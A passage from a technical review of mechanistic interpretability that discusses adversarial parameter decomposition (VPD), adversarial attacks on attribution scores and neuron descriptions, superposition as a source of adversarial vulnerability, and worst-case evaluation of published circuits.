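This is smallest when g is about 0.98, so training marks both neurons as important. If the method compared the average prediction with the original output instead, the error would be zero for every g. The penalty would then push g to 0, and the method would mark both neurons as unimportant.

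SPD found the known mechanisms in all the networks used to test APD, and in two harder ones where APD struggled. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) then applied SPD to GPT-2 small, using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. It found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing a few that responded to one athlete's name made the model much less likely to name that athlete's sport, but had little effect on its prediction for the other sentence.

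Christensen and Smith also found a new way for a decomposition to fail. When it explains only a few inputs, most of its subcomponents are not needed, and training can use them to form a new, smaller computation that the original model never performs. The researchers therefore masked a random selection of layers at each step and left the others unchanged, so that the decomposition could not depend on any one subcomponent being present.

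### Adding an optimiser that tries to break the answer

Bushnaq and colleagues found that random masks were not enough for language models. After training with random masks alone, an optimiser could find masks that made the model's output worse than random guessing, even though it altered only subcomponents marked as unimportant. Their method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), therefore includes this search in the training:

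1. Predict the importance of every subcomponent for each word in a batch of text.
2. Choose values of r and build the masks from them.
3. Run the masked model and measure how far its predictions are from the original model's.
4. Compute the gradient of that difference with respect to every r, and move each r in the direction that increases it, keeping it between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat the search, then adjust the subcomponents and the importance predictor to reduce the difference under the resulting masks.

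The full objective is a weighted sum of five losses. D is the KL divergence between the original and masked predictions, and both penalties on g are averages over the words in the batch.

| Loss | Quantity | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Largest average D that the search finds | Subcomponents marked unimportant are safe to remove in damaging combinations |
| Random | Average D with each r drawn uniformly | They are also safe to remove in typical combinations |
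| Importance | Σ g^p | Few subcomponents are important for each word |
| Frequency | Σ g^p × log₂(1 + total of g^p over the batch) | Subcomponents with several unrelated roles split up |
| Leftover | Mean squared entry of W − Σ U_c V_cᵀ | The subcomponents add up to the original weights |

The frequency loss is needed because one rank-one matrix can contain two unrelated mechanisms. Suppose such a matrix is fully important for 500 words in a batch, with each mechanism responsible for 250 of them. Splitting the matrix in two doesn't change the importance loss. It lowers the frequency loss, before averaging, from 500 × log₂(501), or about 4,480, to 2 × 250 × log₂(251), or about 3,990, so the frequency loss favours the split.

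The leftover, the part of W that the subcomponents fail to capture, always has an importance of zero. The search can therefore add or remove any amount of it, which makes it hard to hide a computation there.

Bushnaq and colleagues also restrict the search. Inactive mechanisms each add a little noise to a network's activations, and this noise normally cancels. An unrestricted optimiser could remove only the negative contributions on one input, leaving the rest to add up to a large error. In evaluation, the search must therefore use the same values for every text in a batch. During training, it carries its values over from one batch to the next and takes only three steps on each, so it cannot tailor them to one text. How robust a decomposition should be is still an open question.

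### What the method found in a small language model

VPD split 24 weight matrices in a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were ever used, and an average of 205 were needed per word.

Training against damaging combinations also helped in the simpler case where the masks removed most of the unimportant material. In that case, the masked model did much worse in a comparison run without the adversarial loss. The account is still approximate, because keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raised the model's average loss on text from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level the original model had reached after 12 percent of its training.

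If the lookup-table argument is right, VPD should not use more subcomponents just because more are available. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by varying the number available from half to four times the usual, and the number in use stayed roughly constant. In transcoders, which imitate a layer using a larger set of simple units, the number in use grew with the number available.

However, repeated runs produce different subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in a run from another random start. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.48 for the directions the subcomponents write to and 0.52 for those they read from, compared with about 0.13 before training. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a set of subcomponents can survive adversarial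 ablation without being the only correct one.

### The pronoun experiment

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents responsible for this prediction. They left the subcomponents unchanged and learned new importance values, with a loss that rewards a high probability for "her" and penalizes total importance. They did this in three ways: with the importance values themselves as masks, as in ordinary mask learning; with random masks; and with both random and adversarial masks.

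| Masks used in the search | Subcomponents found | Probability of "her" with importances as masks | With random masks | With adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importances only | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | not reported | not reported | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

An optimiser can almost eliminate the prediction of "her" by changing only the masks of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents, even though the set of six looks like a complete explanation. Four of the six carry the information that the subject is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The same six also predict "her" after "The lady lost". On the original sentence, they pass the random test with a higher probability of "her" than the full model gives.

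The six do matter, since they correspond closely to the strongest pathways in the set of 150, and removing one of them from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". But according to Bushnaq and colleagues, the six don't suppress the pathways that favour other words. A random mask rarely activates enough of those pathways at once to change the answer, but the optimiser can find a combination that does.

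Random masks did expose some weakness on the second sentence. After "The lady lost", the six gave "her" a probability of 0.895 with importances as masks but only 0.275 with random masks. So a researcher could have found part of the problem without an adversarial search, by testing similar sentences.

"The prince lost his crown" gave similar results. The model assigns "his" a probability of 0.512, and the adversarial search found 160 subcomponents that kept it at 0.383 under attack. Of the 150 subcomponents in the princess set, 95 reappeared at the same positions. Ordinary mask learning again found only six, which were not robust. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess sentence with those six, the model predicted "his", which suggests that it uses male pronouns unless something signals a female subject.

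Several details weaken the comparison between 6 and 150. The penalty on importance was about 11 times heavier in the search that found six, so the adversarial masks are not the only reason for the difference in size. The larger set also had an advantage in the final test, because its search had trained against the same kind of four-step attack. Bushnaq and colleagues infer that all 150 probably play some role, since the optimiser would otherwise have removed them, but this assumes the optimiser works well.

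They also treat it as a warning sign that small sets often predict the right word more confidently than the full model. But the set of 150 does this too, giving the right word a probability of 1.000 when its importances are used as masks. The loss encourages overconfidence because it rewards any increase in the probability of "her". Matching the model's full set of predictions, an option they describe, would remove that incentive.

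### The bracket experiment

The second case gives a more direct check against the full model, which assigns the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547 after the text "< u , v". The adversarial search found 158 subcomponents for this prediction. Ordinary mask learning found 14, and these 14 failed completely under adversarial masks. The heavier penalty was only twice the lighter one, a smaller difference than in the first case, so the penalties are less likely to explain such a large gap.

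Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the subcomponents that write the output of attention in the model's second layer. In the full model, this reduced the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015, so the prediction depends on them. They also removed the same subcomponents from the set of 158 and tested the result with two kinds of mask. With adversarial masks, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the result in the full model. With the importances as masks, it stayed at about 1.000, which would have suggested that these subcomponents were irrelevant.

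This is stronger evidence than the sizes of the sets, because the set of subcomponents was the same in both tests and the full model provided an independent answer to compare the results with. The evidence still comes from one removal on one short prompt.

### What this implies for published circuits

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the same problem probably affects any method that learns masks without an adversarial search, which would include much of the published work on circuits. They reason that such methods test a circuit with the rest of the network removed in only one way. Pruned circuits in weight-sparse models support this conclusion, since they too produced the right answers by routes that the full models did not use.

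The conclusion is nevertheless an extrapolation from a few prompts in one small model. The units also differ, because most published circuits consist of neurons, attention heads or the connections between them. Many circuit searches learn one mask for many examples, which leaves less room to exploit the peculiarities of a single sentence, and they often replace components with values from another prompt instead of deleting them. An adversarial search over the discarded parts of those circuits would test the conclusion directly. For a circuit found by Edge Pruning, for instance, the optimiser could vary the mix of real and altered values that each discarded connection carries.

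## Whether attributions on adversarial examples are artefacts

An optimiser can change attribution scores by altering the input as well as the masks. Researchers disagree about whether the altered scores are artefacts, partly because the word "adversarial" covers three different situations. A slight change to an image may change the classifier's prediction, in which case different neurons ought to matter. A slight change may also affect only the scores and not the prediction, which looks more like a fault in the attribution method. Or someone may alter the images that researchers use to describe a neuron in words, which changes the description but not the network.

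### When the prediction changes

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, measured how strongly each channel of an image classifier reacts to an attack. For N images x and their altered versions x′, the sensitivity of neuron m is:

sensitivity(m) = (1/N) Σ ‖F_m(xᵢ) − F_m(xᵢ′)‖₁ / d

F_m(x) is the neuron's output map, d is the number of values in the map, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. If a map of four values goes from (1, 0, 2, 1) to (1, 1, 2, 3), the differences add up to 3 and the sensitivity is 3/4 = 0.75.

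This formula measures how much a neuron changes, which may not match its effect on the output. Zhang and colleagues therefore also scored neurons near the output by their contribution to the wrong class, which is the neuron's activation multiplied by its weight to that class. In a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the rank correlation between the two scores averaged 0.43. Some of that agreement may only reflect scale, because neither score adjusts for a neuron's usual range, so neurons with large activations tend to rank high on both.

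In a second test, which used ordinary images, Zhang and colleagues scaled down the activations of the most sensitive tenth of neurons. When they multiplied these activations by 0.95, the classifier resisted attacks slightly better and lost little accuracy. At about 0.7 it stopped working, whereas the same treatment of less sensitive neurons did little harm. So the neurons that attacks disturb most also carry information that the network needs to classify ordinary images.

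Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, looked at the direction in which attacks change neurons' activations. They ranked neurons by importance for each class on ordinary images, for example by how far the class's score fell when they ablated the neuron. They then attacked five CIFAR-10 classifiers and recorded the average change in activation.

| Neurons important for | Attack succeeded | Attack failed |
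|---|---|---|
| The true class | −33% | −48% |
| The wrong class that the network chose | +33% | not applicable |
| Other classes | +0.2% | −4% |
| No class | −0.2% | −12% |

Failed attacks weakened the true class's neurons even more than successful ones did, but successful attacks also activated the neurons of a rival class. Some such shift is inevitable near the output, where the class scores depend directly on the activations. But Kulkarni and Weng had chosen the neurons using ordinary images, so the attacks worked at least partly through neurons that the network normally uses. All five classifiers had been trained on adversarial examples, so attacks on other networks may work differently.

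Kulkarni and Weng turned the finding into a defence that runs the network twice. The first run predicts the class, and the second keeps only the 50 neurons most important for that class, out of 512 or 640 in the layer. In one classifier, this raised accuracy under a standard set of attacks from 56.2 to 59.6 percent, while keeping 50 random neurons per class gave no improvement. The gain shrank to 1.8 percentage points when they designed attacks against the defence itself. It vanished unless they added noise to the image in the first run, because an attack that makes the first run misclassify the image also makes the second run keep the wrong neurons.

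Ghorbani and Zou used Shapley values to find the channels that make Inception-v3 vulnerable to an adversarial attack. Their performance measure was the attack's success rate minus the accuracy on ordinary images. Ablating the 16 channels with the highest values cut the success rate from nearly 100 percent to 0.1 percent and ordinary accuracy from 74 to 67 percent. When they selected channels by conductance instead, they had to ablate 20 for the same protection, and ordinary accuracy fell to 53 percent.

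However, a new attack on the ablated network still worked, so the 16 channels were not the only weak points. The Shapley values therefore identified the channels that one particular attack relied on.

Ghorbani and Zou also report a rank correlation of only 0.3 between these values and the channels' values for ordinary accuracy, and infer that channels interact differently on adversarial images. Their performance measure exaggerates that difference. Shapley values are additive across performance measures, so each channel's value here is its contribution to the attack minus its contribution to ordinary accuracy, and this subtraction lowers the correlation with the ordinary accuracy values.

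In all of these experiments, the network's output did change. Attributions to different neurons on the altered image may accurately explain the new output. They are misleading only if someone uses them to explain the output on the original image.

### When only the attribution changes

Early attacks on attributions kept the prediction fixed. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first well-known ones, in which Ghorbani, Abid and Zou searched for a slight change to an image that would make different pixels rank as most important without changing the predicted class. Dombrowski and colleagues then also required the network's outputs to stay close to the original outputs, so that even its confidence would barely change.

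A small example shows why this is possible. Let f(x, y) = min(x, y), which a network can compute with a single ReLU as x − ReLU(x − y). At (1.00, 1.01) the output is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0), so all the attribution goes to x. At (1.01, 1.00) the output is still 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1). The gradient has turned by 90 degrees even though the input moved by only 0.014.

The graph of this function is two flat slopes that meet in a ridge, and the two points lie on opposite sides of it. A ReLU network's output consists of a great many such flat pieces. On a smooth surface, the gradient can turn only as fast as the surface curves. For a short step of length δ,

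change in the gradient ≤ δ × |ξ|

where ξ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, in absolute size, and measures the curvature in the most curved direction. A ReLU network has no curvature on its flat pieces and an abrupt turn at every ridge, so no such limit applies there.

Averaging over noise smooths the ridge. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the two gradients in the example become (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53), which are only about 6 degrees apart. Integrated gradients does not help because, with a baseline of (0, 0), each straight path stays on its own side of the ridge. It therefore gives all the credit to x at one point and to y at the other.

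Each raw gradient correctly describes the effect of very small changes at its own point. But at both points, lowering either input by more than 0.01 lowers the output, so the nearly even split better describes the effect of those larger changes.

Wang and colleagues proved that if the network's output never exceeds F in absolute size, the gradient of the network smoothed with noise s changes by at most 2F/s² per unit of distance the input moves. Doubling the noise cuts this limit to a quarter, but the limit is still too loose to guarantee anything for realistic attacks. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 on the 0 to 255 scale moves the image about 1.7. With F = 1 and s = 0.5, the limit would then allow the gradient to change by up to 14, although the smoothed gradient of a probability is never longer than 0.8.

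The experimental evidence for averaging gradients is stronger than the theoretical guarantee. Wang and colleagues attacked the attribution scores of 500 to 1,000 images from each of three datasets. Scores from averaged gradients changed less than those from raw or integrated gradients on most measures, and the difference was clearest on ImageNet.

Researchers can also smooth the network itself. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, log(1 + e^(βt))/β, which has the same shape but with a rounded corner. With β = 10, the gradient at (1.00, 1.01) in the example is (0.525, 0.475), almost the same as with the noise. The output also changes, from 1.00 to 0.94, so the scores describe a slightly different function.

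Wang and colleagues instead penalized the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian during training. On CIFAR-10, this made the scores much harder to change, about as much as training on adversarial examples did, with little loss of accuracy. But it requires training a new network, which may not rely on the same pixels or neurons as the old one. Someone who needs to explain an existing network can smooth its gradients without retraining it, but this takes many extra runs and loses some local detail.

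These experiments scored input pixels, but the geometry is the same for gradients with respect to hidden neurons, because the layers after them also contain ridges.

### When only the description changes

Some tools describe what a neuron responds to by running a set of images, called the probing dataset, through the network and recording which image regions activate the neuron most. Network Dissection compares those regions with labelled objects, materials and colours and picks the best match. MILAN uses a language model to write a short description of the regions.

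Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, added imperceptible Gaussian noise to the probing images without changing the network. The noise's standard deviation is given here as a fraction of the full pixel range. The share of neurons whose description changed in the last convolutional layer of VGG16, a classifier trained to recognise places, was as follows.

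| Noise | Network Dissection | MILAN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 18% |
| 0.02 | 6% | 29% |
| 0.05 | 18% | 42% |

Earlier layers were more stable under Network Dissection, with no changes in the third block of layers at a noise level of 0.02. The MILAN figures depend on how different two descriptions must be to count as a change. Srivastava and colleagues set a cutoff on an automatic similarity score after judging 500 pairs by hand. Under that cutoff, a switch from "plants" to "green grass" counts as a change.

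Designed noise had a much larger effect. For each neuron, an optimiser altered fewer than 10 percent of the probing images, changing pixel values by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The changes lowered the neuron's activation on regions that matched its current description and raised it on regions that matched another. This changed the Network Dissection label of 96 percent of the neurons in the same VGG16 layer, and gave 49 percent of them a label that the researchers had picked in advance. One neuron's label changed from "bus" to "bed". Labels for colours and textures were harder to change than labels for objects.

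None of this bears directly on importance, because the weights and every neuron's effect on the output stayed the same. The new label has some basis, since the neuron does respond to the altered pictures of beds, but that doesn't show that it responds the same way to ordinary ones. Researchers who use such a tool to interpret a neuron can therefore get its meaning wrong even if they scored its importance correctly.

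### Outside normal operation, or part of it

The argument for calling adversarial effects artefacts depends on the purpose of the explanation. Fong and Vedaldi objected to the swirls and marks they found because images containing them almost never occur in normal use. If the aim is to explain ordinary predictions, it makes sense to average away effects that ordinary inputs never produce.

Ilyas and colleagues argued the opposite in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). In their view, images contain patterns that help predict the label but that a slight change to the image can alter. Networks learn these patterns because they improve accuracy, and attacks exploit them. If so, a score that highlights such a pattern is correct, and smoothing it away removes part of the explanation.

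One of their experiments, which Gorton and Lewis (2025) summarise in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used deliberately mislabelled images. Suppose an attack alters a picture of a dog until a classifier labels it "cat", and the researcher gives it the same label. A new network trained on many such pictures learns to recognise cats in unaltered photographs. The network could not have learned this from the visible content of the pictures, so the alterations must contain information that also holds for unaltered photographs.

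Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, found adversarial directions by reading them from a network's weights. Their small classifier of handwritten digits has a bilinear layer, which multiplies weighted sums together and has no ReLU. The score for a digit is therefore an exact sum:

score = Σ λᵢ (vᵢ · x)²

Here x is the image after a first linear step, each vᵢ is a pattern, and λᵢ sets how strongly a match with that pattern raises or lowers the score. From the patterns for "3", they calculated a faint overlay to add to any image. The overlay does not look like a 3, but it lowered accuracy and increased wrong answers of "3" more than the same overlay with its pixels shuffled. They made it without an optimiser or any images, so the weakness was part of the function the network had learned. They describe it as a toy version of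 what Ilyas and colleagues proposed.

A second overlay makes it harder to choose between the two views. Pearce and colleagues trained another network without adding noise to its training images, and the network learned accidental patterns in pixels at the edge of the picture. Fewer than 1 percent of the images use those pixels, yet an overlay confined to them also misled the network. A score that highlights the edge pixels would be correct about the network's weights but irrelevant to almost all of the network's predictions.

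Fragile patterns cannot fully explain adversarial examples either, because Daniely and Mehalel's proof applies to networks with random weights, which have not learned any patterns from data.

### Interference between features

A newer explanation starts from the number of features a network has to represent. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in a layer's activations, usually spread over many neurons. A layer with 500 neurons can have at most 500 directions at right angles to each other. If it represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, and activating one feature slightly activates others. Researchers call this superposition.

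Few features are active at once on ordinary inputs, so overlaps between features cause little interference. But an attacker can activate many features together, and their small effects on a target feature add up, as small shifts in many pixels do.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, using a task whose correct answer is always known. The network receives evidence for several classes and must pick the class with the most evidence, but a narrow middle layer forces it to represent the classes in fewer dimensions than there are classes.

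Suppose four inputs a, b, c and d, one per class, share two dimensions, so that the network stores only a − c and b − d. It uses these as the scores for classes A and B, and their negatives as the scores for C and D. With a = 1, b = 0.8 and the others at 0, it correctly predicts A. If a and d then fall by 0.06 while b and c rise by 0.06, the score for A falls to 0.94 − 0.06 = 0.88, and the score for B rises to 0.86 + 0.06 = 0.92. The network now predicts B, although a is still the largest input. Half of the change in the gap between the two scores comes from c and d, which are irrelevant to the choice between A and B.

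In general, the most efficient attack from class j to class k changes each input in proportion to

vᵢ · (w_k − w_j)

where vᵢ is the direction in which input i moves the middle layer, and w_j and w_k are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with attacks that an optimiser had found. The cosine similarity was 0.92 to 0.97, against about 0 for random directions. When the middle layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

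The theory also explains why an attack on one network often works on another. When the inputs varied independently, networks trained from different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement each time, 98 percent transferred.

The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the output of a CIFAR-10 classifier and tested whether overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on uninvolved classes. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Part of the 0.89 is unavoidable, because ten class scores that depend on only two numbers have to move together. In a classifier without the narrow layer, the correlation was 0.14 under the mildest regularisation they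 tried, and reached 0.79 only when stronger regularisation had compressed the activations into about eight effective dimensions. They conclude that interference is enough to cause adversarial examples but may not be necessary. They measured overlaps only at the output layer, so interference in earlier layers could explain more than these correlations show.

Gorton and Lewis studied earlier layers, using less direct measurements. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, training on adversarial examples reduced the amount of superposition. For ResNet18, an image classifier, they used sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few learned features. In the last block, an average of 126 features were active on ordinary images, 128 under a one-step attack and 351 under a stronger, many-step attack. The increase fits the theory, but an autoencoder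 may also produce spurious features when activations are unusual. The autoencoders also reconstructed activations more accurately in robustly trained versions of the network, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They could not change superposition in a real network to test whether this affected robustness.

Interference can also account for the mislabelled images. According to Gorton and Lewis, the alterations contain mixtures of useful features, so a new network can still learn from them. This explanation differs from that of Ilyas and colleagues, who attribute the fragility to the pattern itself. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how its direction overlaps with those of other features.

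If the interference account is right, an attribution score computed on the altered image can correctly identify the neurons that raised "cat". It would still be a mistake to read those neurons as evidence of cat-like content, because many of them belong to unrelated features.

### Why robust training gives clearer gradients

If fragile patterns or interference make gradients hard to read, networks trained to resist attacks should have clearer ones. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli found that they do. They trained one new network on only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on only the pixels with the smallest. If gradients identify useful pixels, the first network should be more accurate.

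For ordinary ResNets, on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was less accurate whenever under 40 percent of the pixels were kept. For robustly trained networks it was more accurate, and more so the larger the attacks used in training. This test shows which pixels contain information about the label, and these may differ from the pixels that the original network used.

Shah and colleagues therefore built images in which they knew which part determined the label. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a meaningless square pattern in the other, with their positions chosen at random. Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99 percent accuracy, and blanking out the square changed almost no predictions. Yet the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both the square and the digit, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

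They propose that the gradient highlights places where a digit appears in other images. When they always put the digit in the top half, the ordinary networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit. In the terms used for neurons, the network is sensitive to the pixels of the square but does not need them. The gradient accurately measures this sensitivity but does not show what produced this prediction.

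They proved a version of this for a simplified dataset in which each example is ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, and the rest are 0. An ordinary network of unlimited width can have equally large gradients on all of the first five positions, whichever one holds the signal. Multiplying each gradient by its input would fix the problem here, because positions holding 0 would score zero. The usual activation-times-gradient score for neurons also gives irrelevant neurons zero when they are completely inactive, but not when they are active and simply don't help.

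Robust training could work by discarding fragile patterns or by reducing interference, so the clearer gradients it produces do not show which account of adversarial examples is right. It also produces a different network, whose gradients may reveal little about an ordinary network trained for the same task. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, robust training raised accuracy under a strong attack from 0.1 to 37 percent but lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 91 to 85 percent.

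### An experiment to separate the accounts

A decisive test would vary the two proposed causes independently. Researchers could create images with or without a fragile pattern that predicts the label, and train networks with or without enough dimensions to keep every feature separate. The table shows which explanation predicts successful attacks for each combination.

| | Enough dimensions | Too few dimensions |
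|---|---|---|
| No fragile pattern | neither | interference |
| Fragile pattern present | fragile features | both |

Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks already cover data without a fragile pattern, both with and without interference, and the results match the interference account. The important missing case is a network without interference trained on data with a fragile pattern. If attacks on that network succeed by changing the pattern, Ilyas and colleagues' mechanism works without interference. If deeper networks are vulnerable even with neither interference nor a fragile pattern, there must be another cause, as there is in networks with random weights.

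Even if the cause were known, it would still be unclear whether an attribution for an ordinary image should include the neurons that attacks exploit. Researchers could test this by finding the direction in which an attack moves a layer's activations, removing only that direction on ordinary images, and comparing the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing other directions in which activations vary equally. If accuracy does not fall, the network does not rely on that direction in normal operation, and averaging its effect away is justified. If accuracy falls more than in the comparison, the network uses that direction and the attribution should show it.

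Existing ablations are weak evidence for the second result. Removing the 16 channels that an attack relied on also lowered Inception-v3's accuracy on ordinary images, whereas removing random channels did not. But a single channel can contribute to several features, so it may be useful for reasons unrelated to the attack.

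## Whether random or worst-case ablation gives the truer account

Random ablation and adversarial ablation can lead to opposite conclusions about the same neurons. A wrong account of a network can pass a random test but fail when an optimiser searches for damaging combinations. But if the optimiser can choose a new combination for every input, an account that most researchers would call right can fail too. The dispute is about which ablations should count as a test of whether an account is correct.

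### A hundred small effects

Suppose an account of a network leaves out 100 neurons that feed into the output, each with an activation of 1. Fifty have a weight of 0.1 and fifty have a weight of −0.1, so together they add 5 − 5 = 0 to the output.

Now multiply each activation by its own random mask, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Such a mask has a variance of 1/12, so the output moves with a standard deviation of

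√(100 × 0.1² / 12) ≈ 0.29

About one random draw in 2,000 shifts the output by more than 1. An adversary that removes only the neurons with positive weights shifts it by 5, or 17 standard deviations, which no feasible number of random draws would reach.

It is debatable whether the network uses these neurons. One argument that it doesn't is that their effects sum to zero, so removing them all changes nothing, and removing a random part of them changes little. Listing them would make an account longer and hardly more accurate. The opposing argument is that the output stays the same only while the two halves cancel, so deleting just one half would change it. Such cancellation was the reason for adopting the stricter rule.

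Looking at more inputs helps show whether the cancellation is a stable part of how the network works. If the activations are 1 on every input, it is stable, and removing the positive half shifts every output by 5. But if each activation is 1 or −1 at random on other inputs, removing the same fifty neurons typically shifts the output by only about 0.7 (0.1 × √50), and the shift of 5 was peculiar to one input.

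### Making the adversary choose once

Bushnaq and colleagues train their method, VPD, against adversarial ablations, but they argue against demanding complete robustness. In their toy case, a network holds more circuits than it has neurons, so the inactive circuits interfere slightly with the active ones. As with the 100 neurons, an unrestricted adversary could change the output by keeping only the interference of one sign, so even the correct list of circuits would fail the test.

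This is why VPD's evaluation makes the adversary choose one value per subcomponent for a whole batch of texts. A choice that exploits the noise in one text then gains little on the others. Ideally the same values would apply to the entire dataset, but that would take too much computation in training.

Training is less strict because each place in the batch has its own values. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that a search that keeps reusing its values could get stuck at a poor solution and make the adversarial loss useless, so they evaluate the result with a new search that takes more steps.

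They justify the restriction by how people would use a decomposition. Someone who wanted to erase a model's knowledge of biology might remove the subcomponents that matter only on biology texts, using one mask for every input. That mask is unlikely to match the noise in some unrelated text, and if it did, the damage would be limited to that text. A systematic flaw, however, could spoil the model on many unrelated texts. They propose judging an account by whether it survives the ablations people expect to perform, on the inputs they care about. They don't find this answer fully satisfying.

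They argue that inactive circuits are "used" to some extent, but that this matters only in exponentially rare cases and leaving these circuits out makes the description far shorter. That seems right for the toy case. But such cases are rare only among random choices, and an optimiser finds them routinely.

### What longer attacks find

VPD's decomposition is still vulnerable to attack under the restriction. The adversary below had to use the same values across a batch of 128 texts, each 512 tokens (words or word pieces) long.

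| Steps of the attack | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most ln(50,277), or about 10.8. After 160 steps the masked model has a much higher divergence, so it must be giving high probability to wrong tokens. Random masks raised the loss on ordinary text only from 2.71 to 2.84.

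These figures could reflect real flaws in the decomposition or an adversary that can still fit noise. The adversary adjusts about 39,000 numbers, one per subcomponent, and the batch has about 65,500 token positions, so the adversary cannot tailor its choices to every position. That suggests systematic flaws, but 39,000 adjustable numbers is still a lot for 128 texts. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is less robust than they would like and suspect that much higher robustness is achievable.

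The number of steps is also a poor measure of robustness, because it depends on the optimiser. A better optimiser might do in 20 steps what this one does in 160. Any attack gives only a lower bound on the worst possible damage.

One improvement they suggest is to steer the search towards sums of subcomponents that matter on other texts in the batch. These sums arise when researchers merge explanations of different inputs, and the main argument for the strict rule was that it allows such merging.

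### Worst cases among ordinary inputs

A worst-case test can also search over inputs instead of using an optimiser to choose the ablation. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did this for three published circuits. The circuits are made up of connections between attention heads and, where the model has them, whole blocks of neurons. Two are in GPT-2 small. One handles sentences like the Mary and John example, and the other completes a range of years with a later year. The third, in a four-layer attention-only model, names the next parameter to describe in a Python function's documentation.

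For each task, they took 1,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 altered ones and tested all one million pairs. Connections in the circuit carried values from the ordinary prompt, and all other connections carried values from the altered one. They measured the KL divergence between the full model's prediction and the circuit's. In a second test, they matched the prompts as the circuits' discoverers had, for example by keeping the same object and place in both sentences.

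| Circuit | Pairing | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Mary and John | matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Later year | any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Later year | matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Python parameter | any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Python parameter | matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |

The matched test is fairer to the circuits, and it still exposes failures that the averages don't show. The worst Mary and John pair lies 15 standard deviations above the mean. In one case, Rachel gives Brandon a basketball, and the full model correctly predicts "Brandon" while the circuit confidently predicts "Rachel". The later-year circuit did much better. Its top prediction matched the model's even in its ten worst cases under free pairing.

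The causes are less clear. The circuit did especially badly on sentences about a kiss or a necklace, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. But the worst pair involved a basketball, and the dataset has only eight objects.

In the Python task, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same altered prompt, which has a parameter called "file". The circuit often answered "file" even though the original prompt did not contain it, so the discarded connections must have brought the word in. This test cannot show whether those connections normally help to carry parameter names or whether the replacement inserted false information of a kind the model never has to handle.

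A high percentile is a useful compromise between the average and the maximum, because researchers can bound it without an optimiser. Draw n independent pairs, sort their divergences and take the one at rank k = ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where p is the percentile as a fraction and ε is a small safety margin. This value is too low only if at least k of the draws fall below the true percentile, so

P(the bound holds) = P(Binomial(n, p) ≤ k − 1)

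With ε = 0.005, 1,049 draws are enough to bound the 99th percentile with 95 percent confidence. The bound measures how often a circuit fails badly, but not how badly it fails beyond that percentile. In the 100-neuron example, the shift of 5 lies beyond any percentile that sampling could reach.

### Circuits with guarantees

Failing to find a damaging combination does not prove that none exists. For small networks, formal verification can supply the proof. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, start with the whole of an image classifier and try to remove one neuron or channel at a time. They allow a removal only if a verifier proves that

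‖f_C(x; a) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ for every a in H(Z)

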